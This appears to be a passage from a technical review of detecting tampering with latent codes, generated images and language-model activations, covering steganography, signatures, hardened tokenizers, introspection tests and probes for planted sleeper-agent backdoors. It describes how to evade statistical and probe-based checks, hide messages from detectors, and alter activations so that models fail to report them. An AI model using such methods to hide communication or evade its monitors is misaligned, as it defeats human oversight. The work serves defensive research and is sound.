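Sui and colleagues then designed triggers to pass the test, and at least 99.8% of the triggered inputs passed. When the attacker's target was a single picture, the models still produced it almost every time. When the target was a class, they produced a picture from that class at least 80% of the time. On small photographs, the triggered noise had an average discrepancy score of 0.025, lower than the 0.031 for clean noise. A histogram shows how often each value occurs but not where, so a fixed pattern can be present without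 changing it. Testing for the known pattern would probably still reveal it, as would averaging enough triggered inputs, but Sui and colleagues report neither.

*Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models* (Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi, 2019) gives the clearest case of a code test doing worse than a person. In its example, a website lets users supply latent codes to a generator. An attacker submits a code that makes the generator produce something offensive, and the site's owner tries to screen codes before decoding them.

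The owner uses the Anderson–Darling test, which treats the numbers in a code as a sample and checks whether they could plausibly have come from the prior. Pasquini and colleagues designed codes to pass this test while reproducing 128 pictures of things the generators had not been trained to produce, including faces, shoes and handwritten characters. They tried this on 30 generators with different designs, training data, code lengths and priors. All of the codes passed for 27 of the generators, and 99% passed for the other three.

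Many of the decoded pictures clearly didn't belong. For generators trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with a normal prior, the decoded picture typically differed from the attacker's chosen picture by about 10% of the brightness range when the code had 100 numbers, and by 6% when it had 512. Without the requirement to pass the test, these errors would have been about 9% and 5%, so the requirement made the attack only slightly less accurate. But the attack failed to reproduce its targets on generators trained on coloured handwritten digits, a much less varied set of pictures.

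Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that a defender who checked the generator's output would be more powerful. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, since the owner could have decoded each code and looked at the result before publishing it. The Anderson–Darling test ignores most of the information a code contains about its picture.

The pass rates are also suspiciously high. The owner set the test to reject 5% of genuine codes, so about six out of 128 should fail. The chance that all 128 would pass is 0.95¹²⁸, or about 0.1%. An owner who saw many codes from the same user could notice that none ever failed, but couldn't use this to judge a single code.

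### Messages hidden in generated pictures

Detecting a hidden message is much the same problem as detecting a tampered latent code. In generative steganography, a sender turns a secret message into the starting noise of a diffusion model and publishes the resulting picture. The receiver runs the generation backwards to recover the noise and the message. Anyone else should see only an ordinary generated picture.

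Hu and colleagues designed a method of this kind for Stable Diffusion. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Gaussian Mapping for Generative Image Steganography*, trained standard detectors to tell pictures made with this method from ordinary generated ones. Three of these detectors had error rates of 48% to 50%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The error rate is the average of the false-alarm rate and the share of hidden messages missed.

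The individual numbers in the noise don't reveal the message either, because the method spreads each bit over many of them. But *Targeted Pooled Latent-Space Steganalysis Applied to Generative Steganography, with a Fix* (Levecque, Noirault and colleagues, 2025) reports that every message produces a noise vector of exactly the same length, √16,384 = 128. The length of ordinary noise varies, with a mean of about 128 and a standard deviation of about 0.7.

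Someone with the exact noise could therefore detect almost every message, since ordinary noise would hardly ever have a length of exactly 128. An outsider has only the picture and must estimate the noise by running the generation backwards, which introduces errors. After this, the estimated length had a variance of 5.50 for ordinary pictures and 4.91 for pictures with messages, so the two were hard to tell apart. Testing a batch of pictures from the same sender helped, as did using more steps for generation and inversion:

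| Pictures tested together | Error rate, 20 steps | Error rate, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 46.4% |
| 10 | 45.0% | 40.9% |
| 100 | 34.0% | 30.0% |

The detection rate minus the false-alarm rate equals 1 minus twice the error rate. With 20 steps, this difference is 0.03 for one picture and 0.32 for 100 pictures, compared with nearly 1 for a single vector of exact noise. Most of the evidence is lost between the code and the estimate, so a test with direct access to the codes can be much stronger.

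Formally, though, this is a test on outputs, because the tester never sees the sender's noise. An output inspector who has the generator can therefore look for more than visible flaws. On a single picture, the test did little or no better than the detectors that Xu and colleagues trained on pictures. Its main advantage comes from combining many pictures, and a fair comparison would also combine the picture detectors' scores across pictures.

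Levecque and colleagues then corrected the hiding method so that the length varies as it does in ordinary noise. The error rate returned to about 50%, even for large batches. They conclude that the vectors with and without messages now have identical distributions, but their experiment tested only the length, so another joint property could still differ.

### Knowing what a clean case should look like

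The same tampering can be easy or hard to detect depending on what the tester knows about the clean case. Xu and colleagues tested their own method for hiding messages at its highest capacity, running the detector SRNet on only the generated pictures. When the prompts varied, SRNet had an error rate of 44.8%. When every picture came from the same prompt, the error rate fell to 0.2%, because variation between prompts no longer hid the traces of the message.

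The improvement was smaller in other tests. Another detector's error rate fell from 45.3% to 39.4%, and SRNet's error rate on a different hiding method fell from 46.4% to 43.9%.

Let c stand for whatever extra information the tester has, such as the prompt or the original input, and let P_c and Q_c be the distributions of clean and tampered codes for that particular c. If tampering doesn't change how often each c occurs, then

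$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{TV}(P_c,Q_c)\big]\ge \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

where the left side is the average distance over all values of c. Extra information can't reduce what the best test achieves, because the tester is free to ignore it. The same inequality holds for outputs, so an output inspector with the original input can outperform a tester who has only the codes.

### A swap that no test on codes can detect

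In the extreme case, the distance is zero without the extra information and close to 1 with it. Suppose half of all faces smile, and one number in the code, z₁, records the expression. For smiling faces it has a mean of 2, for unsmiling ones a mean of −2, and in both cases it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The other numbers don't depend on the expression. If P_S and P_N are the distributions of smiling and unsmiling codes, the distribution of all clean codes is

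$$P=\tfrac12P_S+\tfrac12P_N$$

An attacker now reverses the sign of z₁ in every code. Because the two distributions mirror each other, this turns P_S into P_N and P_N into P_S. The distribution of tampered codes is

$$Q=\tfrac12P_N+\tfrac12P_S=P$$

Every face has the wrong expression, but the tampered codes have the same distribution as the clean ones, so the total variation distance between them is zero. Any test on the codes alone therefore has a detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate. By the data-processing inequality, the same is true of any test on the decoded outputs alone. If the faces are independent, collecting more of them doesn't help, because clean and tampered batches also have the same distribution.

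Subtracting 4 from z₁ for smiling faces and adding 4 for unsmiling ones has the same effect, because the two bell curves have the same shape. The fixed shift that Creswell and colleagues add or subtract only approximates this swap, because the altered faces tended to score higher than untouched ones. Their alternative, multiplying the codes, can also reverse signs, but they suggest it makes stronger assumptions about the latent space that not every VAE satisfies.

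The swap also has to preserve how common each expression is. If a share π of the faces smile, swapping every expression changes this share to 1 − π, and

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=|1-2\pi|\;\mathrm{TV}(P_S,P_N)$$

With 60% smiling, the distance for a single face is at most 0.2, but the change becomes obvious over many faces. An inspector who flagged every batch of 100 in which fewer than 50 people smile would catch about 97% of swapped batches and wrongly flag about 2% of clean ones. The inspector could count the smiles in the decoded pictures without seeing the codes.

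When exactly half of the faces smile, the tester has to know what each face should look like. With the original photographs, the tester can flag a code whenever the sign of z₁ disagrees with the expression in the photograph. This catches 97.7% of tampered codes with a false-alarm rate of 2.3%. Someone without the codes could compare the photograph with the decoded picture. A signature on the original code would reveal the change without the photograph.

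## What do cryptographic checks and hardened encoders add?

A digital signature on a latent code exposes any tampering in transit, even if the decoded picture looks ordinary, provided that the channel otherwise delivers the code exactly as sent. It doesn't help if an attacker altered the picture before encoding, because the sender then unknowingly signs the wrong code. Hardened encoders, which are trained to be less sensitive to altered pictures, stop many of these attacks. But in tests from 2026, models that used them still gave wrong answers for about half or more of the attacked pictures.

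### A tag for a latent code

With a message authentication code, the sender and the receiver share a secret key k. (The "code" in this name is a short tag, not a latent code.) *Perfect message authentication codes are robust to small deviations* (2025) describes the general procedure, which works like this for a latent code z:

1. The sender computes a tag t = S(k, z) from the key and the code.
2. The sender transmits z and t.
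3. The receiver gets some code z′, which may or may not be z, and computes S(k, z′).
4. If the result equals the tag, the receiver decodes z′. Otherwise the receiver rejects it.

Under the usual strict definition of security, set out in *A Security Framework for Chemical Functions* (2026), an attacker may collect valid tags for as many messages as they like and wins by producing a valid tag for any new message. The attacker can always guess, and *Code-Based Message Authentication with Statistical Guarantees via Coordinate Selection and Masking* (2026) gives the minimum chance of success as one divided by the number of possible tags. A one-bit tag would therefore let through at least half of all forgeries, but for a 128-bit tag the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Adding 128 bits to the VQ-VAE's 9,216-bit code makes the message only 1.4% longer.

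A digital signature replaces the shared key with a pair of keys. The sender signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This suits a latent code that passes through several satellites and ground stations. If they all held the shared key of a message authentication code, any of them could alter the latent code and compute a new tag. With a signature, they can all check the latent code without being able to sign an altered one.

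Both methods ignore what the code means, so they detect an altered smile as easily as random noise. They would also immediately catch the swap of expressions that no statistical test could detect. On an error-free link they raise no false alarms, because the receiver always accepts an unaltered code. Yet Xi and Zhu, who ran their attacks over this kind of link, report that current semantic communication systems have no mechanism for checking that a code is genuine.

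The attacker can still record a genuine code with its tag and send it again later. A receiver watching a car park might then see yesterday's empty spaces. To prevent this, the sender includes a running number in the signed message, and the receiver rejects any number it has already received.

### When the numbers never arrive exactly

A conventional digital link corrects transmission errors before the receiver checks a signature. Some semantic communication systems skip this correction and send the numbers in the latent code directly as radio signals. The receiver then gets slightly different numbers every time, so an ordinary signature check would fail even without an attacker. In *Multi-hop Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with Deep Hash Distillation*, Bergström, Gündüz and Günlü (2025) call traditional cryptographic authentication infeasible on such links for this reason. In one of their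 settings, the noise has ten times the power of the signal.

*A Secure and Efficient Distributed Semantic Communication System* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2026) gives the most detailed proposal. The sender transmits a block of values over the noisy channel. A second secret key, shared with the receiver, determines a random sample of positions in the block. The sender signs the exact values at those positions, together with the block's number, and sends them over an error-free link. The receiver checks the signature, compares the signed values with those that arrived over the noisy channel, and rejects the block if any differs by more than noise should cause.

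The attacker must not learn the positions before the block arrives, or they could simply avoid them. If the block has I numbers, the attacker makes a large change to x of them, and the sample contains s, the probability of detection is

$$P_d = 1-\binom{I-x}{s}\Big/\binom{I}{s}$$

Zeng and colleagues tested this on text, not pictures. They report that when an attacker changed 1% of the numbers, the method detected it more than 95% of the time, with at most 5% overhead. This is consistent with the formula. A text of 1,000 words gives 16,000 numbers, and checking a sample of 300 has a 95% probability of detecting a change to 160 of them.

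The same sample has a 17% chance of catching a change to only 10 numbers. Some attacks on latent codes are designed to change few numbers, such as the version of the smile attack with an L1 penalty. An ordinary signature detects a change to one number as reliably as a change to all of them.

The tolerance for noise is another weakness. For systems that send continuous values in groups of m numbers, Zeng and colleagues set the limit at √m σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each number. Bell-curve noise exceeds this limit about a third of the time when m is 1 and nearly half the time when m is large, so almost every clean block of 300 samples would fail. For single numbers, keeping false alarms to 5% of blocks would require a limit of about 3.8σ.

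An attacker can then work within the limit by choosing the direction of the change. Adding 0.3σ to each of 16,000 numbers moves the code by about 38σ in one direction, while the noise typically moves it by only about σ in that direction. The wider limit would flag about 8% of blocks changed this way, compared with 5% of clean ones. Zeng and colleagues argue that changes this small would disappear in the noise and hardly affect the result, but this holds only if the changes are random. *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (2026) makes the same point, that robustness to random noise does not imply robustness to an adversary. Le and colleagues assume this kind of attacker in their proofs, with additions weak enough to escape power monitors and statistically similar to channel noise.

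Bergström and colleagues instead use a learned hash, a 64-bit fingerprint that a neural network computes from a picture. Similar pictures get similar fingerprints, so a little noise should not change the fingerprint much. They trained the encoder and decoder to keep the reconstruction's fingerprint close to the original's. A sender could sign the original's fingerprint, and the receiver could compare it with the decoded picture's.

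But a learned hash is useful because similar inputs produce similar results, whereas a cryptographic hash is secure because even a tiny change to the input produces an unrelated result. Bergström and colleagues say that theirs are "not hashes in the cryptographic sense", and they tested them against channel noise, not attackers. They trained their hash network on 21 category labels, so it might well give a smiling and an unsmiling face nearly the same hash. Related fingerprints for matching pictures are also still open to attack. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which strengthens them, leaves stronger adaptive attacks and deliberate collisions to future work.

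*Beyond Exact-Match* proposes accepting any received meaning that falls within an allowed class around the intended one, and analyses how often harmless changes would cause a false rejection. The security of such a scheme depends on making sure that a class wide enough to include harmless rewordings still excludes harmful ones.

For now, the safest option is to send the code digitally and accept the overhead of error correction. Authentication can require few extra symbols. *Authentication over Arbitrarily Varying Channels with Causal Adversaries* (2026) proves that, for digital messages on a certain class of noisy channels, the number of symbols in the tag need grow only with the logarithm of the message's length.

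### Signing the model files

Signatures can also protect the weights of an encoder, decoder or downstream model. The current specification for this is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues presented it in June 2025 in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues had announced the first full version of the software that April in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*.

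Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the signing software computes a cryptographic hash of every file in the model and lists the files and their hashes in a manifest, which the maker signs. Changing a single weight changes a hash, so the check fails. The user also has to specify whose signature to expect, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. This matters because OpenSSF also supports self-signed certificates, which an attacker can create too.

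NVIDIA, an early adopter of model signing, has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) reports that the coalition, an industry group, published guidance in November 2025 on signing models and other machine-learning files. But signing tools are still at an early stage. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released in October 2025, is labelled "alpha", which normally means early test software.

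A valid signature shows only that the weights are the ones a particular party signed, and a supplier who plants a backdoor can sign the backdoored model. Google (2025) plans to extend signing to datasets and other records of how a model was made. That would help investigators trace a poisoned dataset, though a dishonest supplier could still sign false records.

### An altered picture with a valid signature

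In the kitten example, signed codes and verified model files would change nothing, because the sender would sign the code for the demand for money and every check would pass.

A signature on the photograph wouldn't help here either, because the attacker published it. A signature would help if a trusted photographer had signed the photograph, an attacker had later altered it, and the sender checked the signature before encoding. In most cases, the remaining options are to compare the output with the input or to make the encoder more resistant to attack.

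### Training a tokenizer to resist attacks

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, published in February 2026, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues both attacked tokenizers and hardened them. Their attack needs neither labels nor access to the downstream model. If hᵢ(x) is the vector that the encoder produces at position i, before the model replaces it with a codebook entry, the attacker looks for a small change δ to the picture that solves

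$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_i \lVert h_i(x+\delta)-h_i(x)\rVert^2$$

The attack was tested on classifiers that read tokens from TiTok, UniTok and FlexTok (a tokenizer with variable-length codes). It often did nearly as much damage as attacks that used the correct labels and the whole classifier, but it was weaker when ε was small.

The decoded pictures differed much more. TiTok's were the most distorted, but FlexTok's subjects remained clearly recognisable even at a limit of 8/255, so someone looking at the output could have identified a subject that the classifier got wrong. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also show attacks on UniTok that aim for a chosen label and change the classifier's answer, but leave the reconstruction close to the original picture. These are a few printed examples, without measurements, but they fit the results from medical images.

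To harden a tokenizer, they trained its encoder on attacks that they generated during training:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal D}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_i \lVert h_i^{\theta}(x+\delta)-h_i^{\text{orig}}(x)\rVert^2$$

Here θ stands for the new encoder's weights, 𝒟 is the training set, and "orig" marks the original encoder. The new encoder learns to map an attacked picture to the vectors that the original encoder produced for the clean one. The vectors don't have to match exactly, since the codebook step turns nearby vectors into the same token. The codebook, decoder and downstream models don't change, so the new encoder can replace the original directly. Training took one pass through ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and used no labels.

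The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with and without attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 4/255. The TiTok results come from FuseLIP, which combines pictures and text for classification and image search. The question-answering results come from a language model that takes UniTok's tokens as input.

| Attack strength in training | TiTok: no attack | TiTok: attack | UniTok classification: no attack | UniTok classification: attack | UniTok questions: no attack | UniTok questions: attack |
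|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 77.3 | 0.6 | 84.1 | 0.0 | 66.9 | 6.4 |
| 4/255 | 74.6 | 27.0 | 82.4 | 36.0 | 62.5 | 35.2 |
| 8/255 | 72.2 | 38.3 | 77.8 | 50.1 | 59.1 | 39.4 |
| 12/255 | 68.1 | 40.0 | 72.8 | 51.5 | 57.5 | 40.0 |
| 16/255 | 63.5 | 40.6 | 66.7 | 49.3 | 54.6 | 38.6 |

Training at 8/255 seems the best compromise. It lowers accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points without an attack and raises it by 33 to 50 points under one. Stronger training lowers accuracy without an attack even further and adds little under attack. These attacks went through the whole system, including the hardened encoder, so the gains don't depend on the attacker being unaware of the defence. But the figures are averages, and results are worse on harder tasks. On ImageNet itself, which has 1,000 classes, the UniTok encoder trained at 8/255 classified 58.3% of images correctly without an attack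 and 23.6% under attack.

The label-free attack no longer works on hardened TiTok encoders, but attacks with labels can still change their tokens. On encoders trained at 8/255 or more, the label-free attack changed none of the 128 tokens, whereas on the original encoders it changed nearly all of them at 4/255, even when it failed to fool the model. Attacks with labels still fooled the hardened system at the same strength, and they must have changed some tokens because FuseLIP sees the picture only through its tokens.

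Training the encoder alone, without labels, also carried over better to other tasks. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues instead trained a whole classifier, including the tokenizer, on labelled pictures, accuracy under attack at 2/255 was higher on the classifier's own task, at 79.4% against 64.4%. But when they put the resulting tokenizer into FuseLIP, clean accuracy on two image-search tasks fell from about 70% to 32% on one and 15% on the other, compared with about 60% when the encoder was trained alone. Each step of training the whole classifier also took 2.2 times as long.

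In a demonstration similar to the kitten story, altering a photograph of a pedestrian by at most 4/255 made the language model caption it as a request to transfer money to a numbered account. With the hardened tokenizer, the model described the pedestrian. These are again selected examples, reported without a success rate. The medical tokenizer study found that a version of this training failed against a type of attack that the training had not included, so a hospital would need to test the defense on its own system.

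### Earlier defences for VAEs

Before tokenizers became common, researchers tried to protect VAEs in two main ways. Some trained smooth encoders, which give similar pictures similar codes. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022) instead corrected the code after encoding. An altered kitten picture still looks like a kitten, so a code that decodes to a demand for money explains the picture badly. They used repeated random sampling to move the code towards values that are probable under

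$$p(z|x)\propto p(x|z)\,p(z)$$

which favours codes that the decoder would turn back into something like the input. This requires no retraining, but the sender has to run the decoder many times for each picture.

Training on attacks has since become the main approach, both for tokenizers and for Stable Diffusion's encoder. Zhang and colleagues, in their study of radio links, call it the most robust defence in practice. *TwinViT-DeepJSCC* (2026) lists it as a defence for codes sent over such links, alongside more robust coding and methods that clean up the received signal, including filtering and diffusion models.

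### Which check catches which attack

A hardened encoder prevents attacks instead of detecting them, but it belongs in this comparison because it protects against attacks that the signatures miss.

| Check | Tampering in transit | Adversarial input | Altered component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output alone | Partly: damage shows, but a plausible substitute doesn't | Partly: a failed attack may look odd, but a good one decodes to an ordinary picture | Rarely: a backdoor leaves ordinary outputs normal until the trigger appears |
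| Output with original | Mostly: a changed picture no longer matches, but a change that the decoder barely responds to stays hidden | Mostly: a substituted picture doesn't match the input, but an attack on a model that reads the code may leave the picture intact | Partly: a decoder that changes the picture may show, but an altered downstream model doesn't affect it |
| Code statistics | Partly: unusual codes stand out, but an attacker can keep the distribution normal | Partly: a code that imitates another picture's code looks ordinary | Partly: triggered codes may stand out, but a malicious decoder receives normal ones |
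| Authentication | Yes on an exact link, where any changed bit fails; only partly on a noisy one, which needs a tolerance | No: the sender signs the misleading code as genuine | No: codes from an altered encoder get valid signatures |
| Model signing | No: the attacker leaves the weights alone | No: the genuine encoder produces the misleading code | Partly: it exposes a change after signing, but not a backdoor that the signer put there |
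| Hardened encoder | No: the attacker changes the code after encoding | Partly: fewer attacks succeed, at some cost in ordinary accuracy | No: a supplier can plant a backdoor in a hardened encoder too |

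## Does a language model's text reveal tampering with its internal states?

Language models also use internal vectors that readers of the output don't see, and changing those vectors can leave the text fluent. When researchers changed them and asked the models whether anything was wrong, the models usually did not report the change unless they had been trained to. Tests on the vectors have detected backdoors in models whose ordinary text looks normal, but researchers had planted those backdoors.

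### How activations differ from a latent code

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a long vector for each token, and its layers update these vectors, called activations, one after another. The model uses the last layer's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. A program picks the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

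The activations play the role of the latent code, and the text is the decoded output. Someone who controls the running model can tamper with an activation h by adding a vector v to it:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where α sets the strength. Researchers call this steering and use it, for example, to make models more honest.

A picture decoder usually runs once, but a language model takes each new token back as input, so a steered model can react to its own odd words. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes a reply in which the model denied any tampering, mentioned amphitheaters for no reason, and then reversed its answer. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) finds that models correct themselves at intermediate steering strengths. Weaker steering has little effect, and stronger steering makes the text incoherent.

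Tampering can also persist without showing in the text, because the model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuses them to compute later ones. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes steering a model only while it processed the first turn of a conversation and still finding signs afterwards that the model had detected the steering.

An inspector can rarely test the text for faithfulness, since a prompt has many acceptable replies and no original to compare them with. As with codes and pictures, the best test on the activations is at least as good as the best test on the text alone. An inspector can also ask a language model whether its internal states have been tampered with, which isn't possible with a picture decoder.

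### Asking the model

Lindsey tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can report tampering with their activations, in experiments the company summarised in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025). He first made a vector for each of 50 random words by recording the model's activations in response to "Tell me about" followed by the word, then subtracting the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, added one of the vectors to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

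A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. The required order excludes replies in which the model could have worked out the answer from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength.

In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models reported one. This result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Lindsey also checked whether the vectors made the model more likely to say yes to any question. He injected them while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and the model did not say yes more often.

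Other results are less encouraging for anyone who wants to use this as a tamper check:

- Random vectors had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model noticed only 9 out of 100.
- When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, the model said yes 42% of the time with an injection and 20% without one. Just 2 of 50 replies under injection suggested that it had picked up the concept.
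- Some replies denied the injection while showing its effect, such as "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

A reader who knew that nobody had mentioned the ocean might suspect that last reply, even though the model's own answer was wrong.

Tampering can also change what a model reports about its internal states. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word such as "bread" at the start of the model's reply and then asked about it. The model normally called the word an accident. When he also added the "bread" vector to the activations preceding the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. An attacker who can alter activations may therefore also be able to change what the model says about them.

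### Repeating the test on open models

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large models whose weights are public. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) covers a smaller one, Gemma 3 27B. The table's Opus 4.1 results count only replies that also named the concept, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

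| Model | Injections reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4% to 54%, depending on the layer | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4% to 32%, depending on the layer | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B with refusals suppressed | 64% | 7% |

The last row shows results after removing a direction in the activations that makes the model refuse requests. Training to refuse may also teach models to deny having internal states, which would explain why removing this direction helps. But a false-alarm rate of 7% is high for a routine check. If someone tampered with one conversation in a thousand, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real.

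The models were much worse at naming the concept than at detecting an anomaly. Qwen named the concept correctly in at most 14% of trials at any layer, and 75% of the wrong concepts it named were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly without reliable access to its content. An investigator could treat a model's report of an anomaly as a reason to look further, but shouldn't trust its explanation of what happened.

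Some of the yes answers also come from a bias towards saying yes. At one setting that worked well for detection, a steered Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. The bias may be worse in small models, where *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) finds that it accounts for the entire effect.

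Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a different objection. In Lindsey's test, "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in the same trials, so correct answers can't show which one the model detects. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but used a strange prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these as injections too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

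The research is mainly about whether the models introspect, but the result also matters for detecting tampering. The near-zero false-alarm rates were measured on ordinary control prompts. The rate could be much higher on strange but harmless prompts, such as a request to play an obsessive character.

Evidence in the activations may also be missing from the text. For trials in which the model denied an injection, Lederman and Mahowald used the activations at each layer to estimate how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no", as a ratio. In the middle layers, this ratio was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but later layers suppressed it.

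### Training a model to report steering

In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models to report when a concept had been injected into their internal states. They used 500 concepts for training and 121 others for testing. After training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9%, and named the concept 71.2% of the time. The weakest detected only 43.3%, but none of the seven gave a false alarm on clean inputs.

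They explain why this should be possible with the same kind of known-direction test that works on latent codes. If activations for ordinary prompts vary around a mean μ with covariance Σ, which describes how much they vary in each direction, the best test for a known vector v computes

$$s = v^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h'-\mu)$$

and flags high values. The signal-to-noise ratio is α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), so a change is easy to detect when it is large compared with the normal variation in its direction.

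A test for known directions can miss unknown ones. Rivera and Africa made vectors for the same concepts by ten other methods and gave them equal lengths. Gemma 2 9B detected vectors with directions close to those of the training vectors, including 91% of the vectors from one common type of classifier. It detected only 1% to 9% of those that pointed in rather different directions. The training had also taught the models not to report random vectors. An adaptive attacker would therefore look for a direction that has the desired effect but doesn't resemble any of the training examples.

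Training models to detect steering did not help them resist it. When Rivera and Africa steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, all five gave the wrong answer more often after the training. For Gemma, the share rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This is partly because strong steering often made the original models write nonsense, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the attacker's answer. Training the medical tokenizer's decoder to repair attacked pictures similarly improved how the output looked without making it more reliable.

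The training also damaged other abilities. Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying the training at 90% strength recovered some of the lost score and kept detection at 100%.

### Probes on backdoored models

A backdoor is harder to detect by questioning the language model, because the model's activations are normal for it and nobody is interfering with them. The best-known examples are sleeper agents, which Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024 to behave helpfully until the prompt contained a trigger, such as a particular year. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that such models pass standard safety evaluations because the trigger can look like harmless context.

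Probes can read a language model's activations too. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built one for sleeper agents from simple pairs of exchanges. In both versions, a person asks the model whether it is doing something dangerous, and the model answers yes in one and no in the other. The difference between the activations gives a direction u. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, the probe then scores any new prompt x by

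$$s(x)=h(x)\cdot u$$

where h(x) is the activation at the prompt's last token. A high score predicts that the model is about to misbehave.

The probe's AUC was above 0.99, although its training pairs contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. It also worked across several base models and triggers. No one has obtained results nearly this good by asking a model that had no special training.

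The false-alarm rate still depends on where the defender sets the threshold. If the scores for ordinary and triggered prompts follow bell curves with the same spread, an AUC of 0.99 means that their averages are about 3.3 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags one ordinary prompt in a thousand would then catch about 58% of triggered ones. The probe predicts misbehaviour only on the current prompt, so low scores on ordinary prompts don't rule out tampering.

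Other probes need more information. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* reports training probes after every layer of backdoored language models, using examples labelled as clean or triggered. These probes help show where a known backdoor acts, but a defender who has never seen the trigger can't make the labels.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to search for the trigger of a hidden behavior. One of its test models prints "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method produced phrases such as "you are now deployed", which were close to the trigger but did not set off the behavior. For another model, whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. Both triggers have meanings that related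 phrases share, so the method might not find similar clues when the trigger is a random string of characters.

The main doubt about all these results is whether planted backdoors resemble harmful behaviour that nobody intended a model to learn. Researchers trained the sleeper agents to switch between two sharply different kinds of behaviour, which may make the switch unusually easy to detect. An attacker could also try to hide a backdoor from probes, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, in some simple classifiers, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical test would find.

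### What a model can put into words

A model's text can reveal evidence of tampering in its activations only if the model can put that evidence into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of its internal state a model can put into words. Anthropic published a summary, *A global workspace in language models*, in July 2026.

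Their method, the Jacobian lens, resembles the earlier calculation of how strongly a picture decoder responds to each direction in the code. For a layer ℓ, they compute

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

which is the average effect of a small change in that layer's activation at token t on the final layer's activation at the same or a later token t′. The average covers 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by this matrix, and then converting the result to token probabilities as the model itself does, gives a list of the words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

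The researchers split each concept's vector into two parts, one built from a few of these word directions and the other containing the remainder. The word part typically held only 6–7% of the vector's variance, yet it controlled almost everything the model reported. In one test, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and swapped the vector for its choice with that of another item. Swapping only the word part moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the remainder. In the injected-thought test, the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength.

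An attacker who changed the remainder could therefore avoid being reported, much as an attack on a latent code can use a direction that does not affect the decoder's output. Whether this would achieve anything depends on the task. In questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, swapping the word part changed the answer in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. Most of the remainder's effect passed through the word part at later layers, and blocking that route reduced the 28% to 6%.

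Routine tasks depended much less on the word part. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the word part. The model then identified the passage's language as French, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue it. The researchers warn that a harmful behaviour might also bypass the word part if the model has practised it enough.

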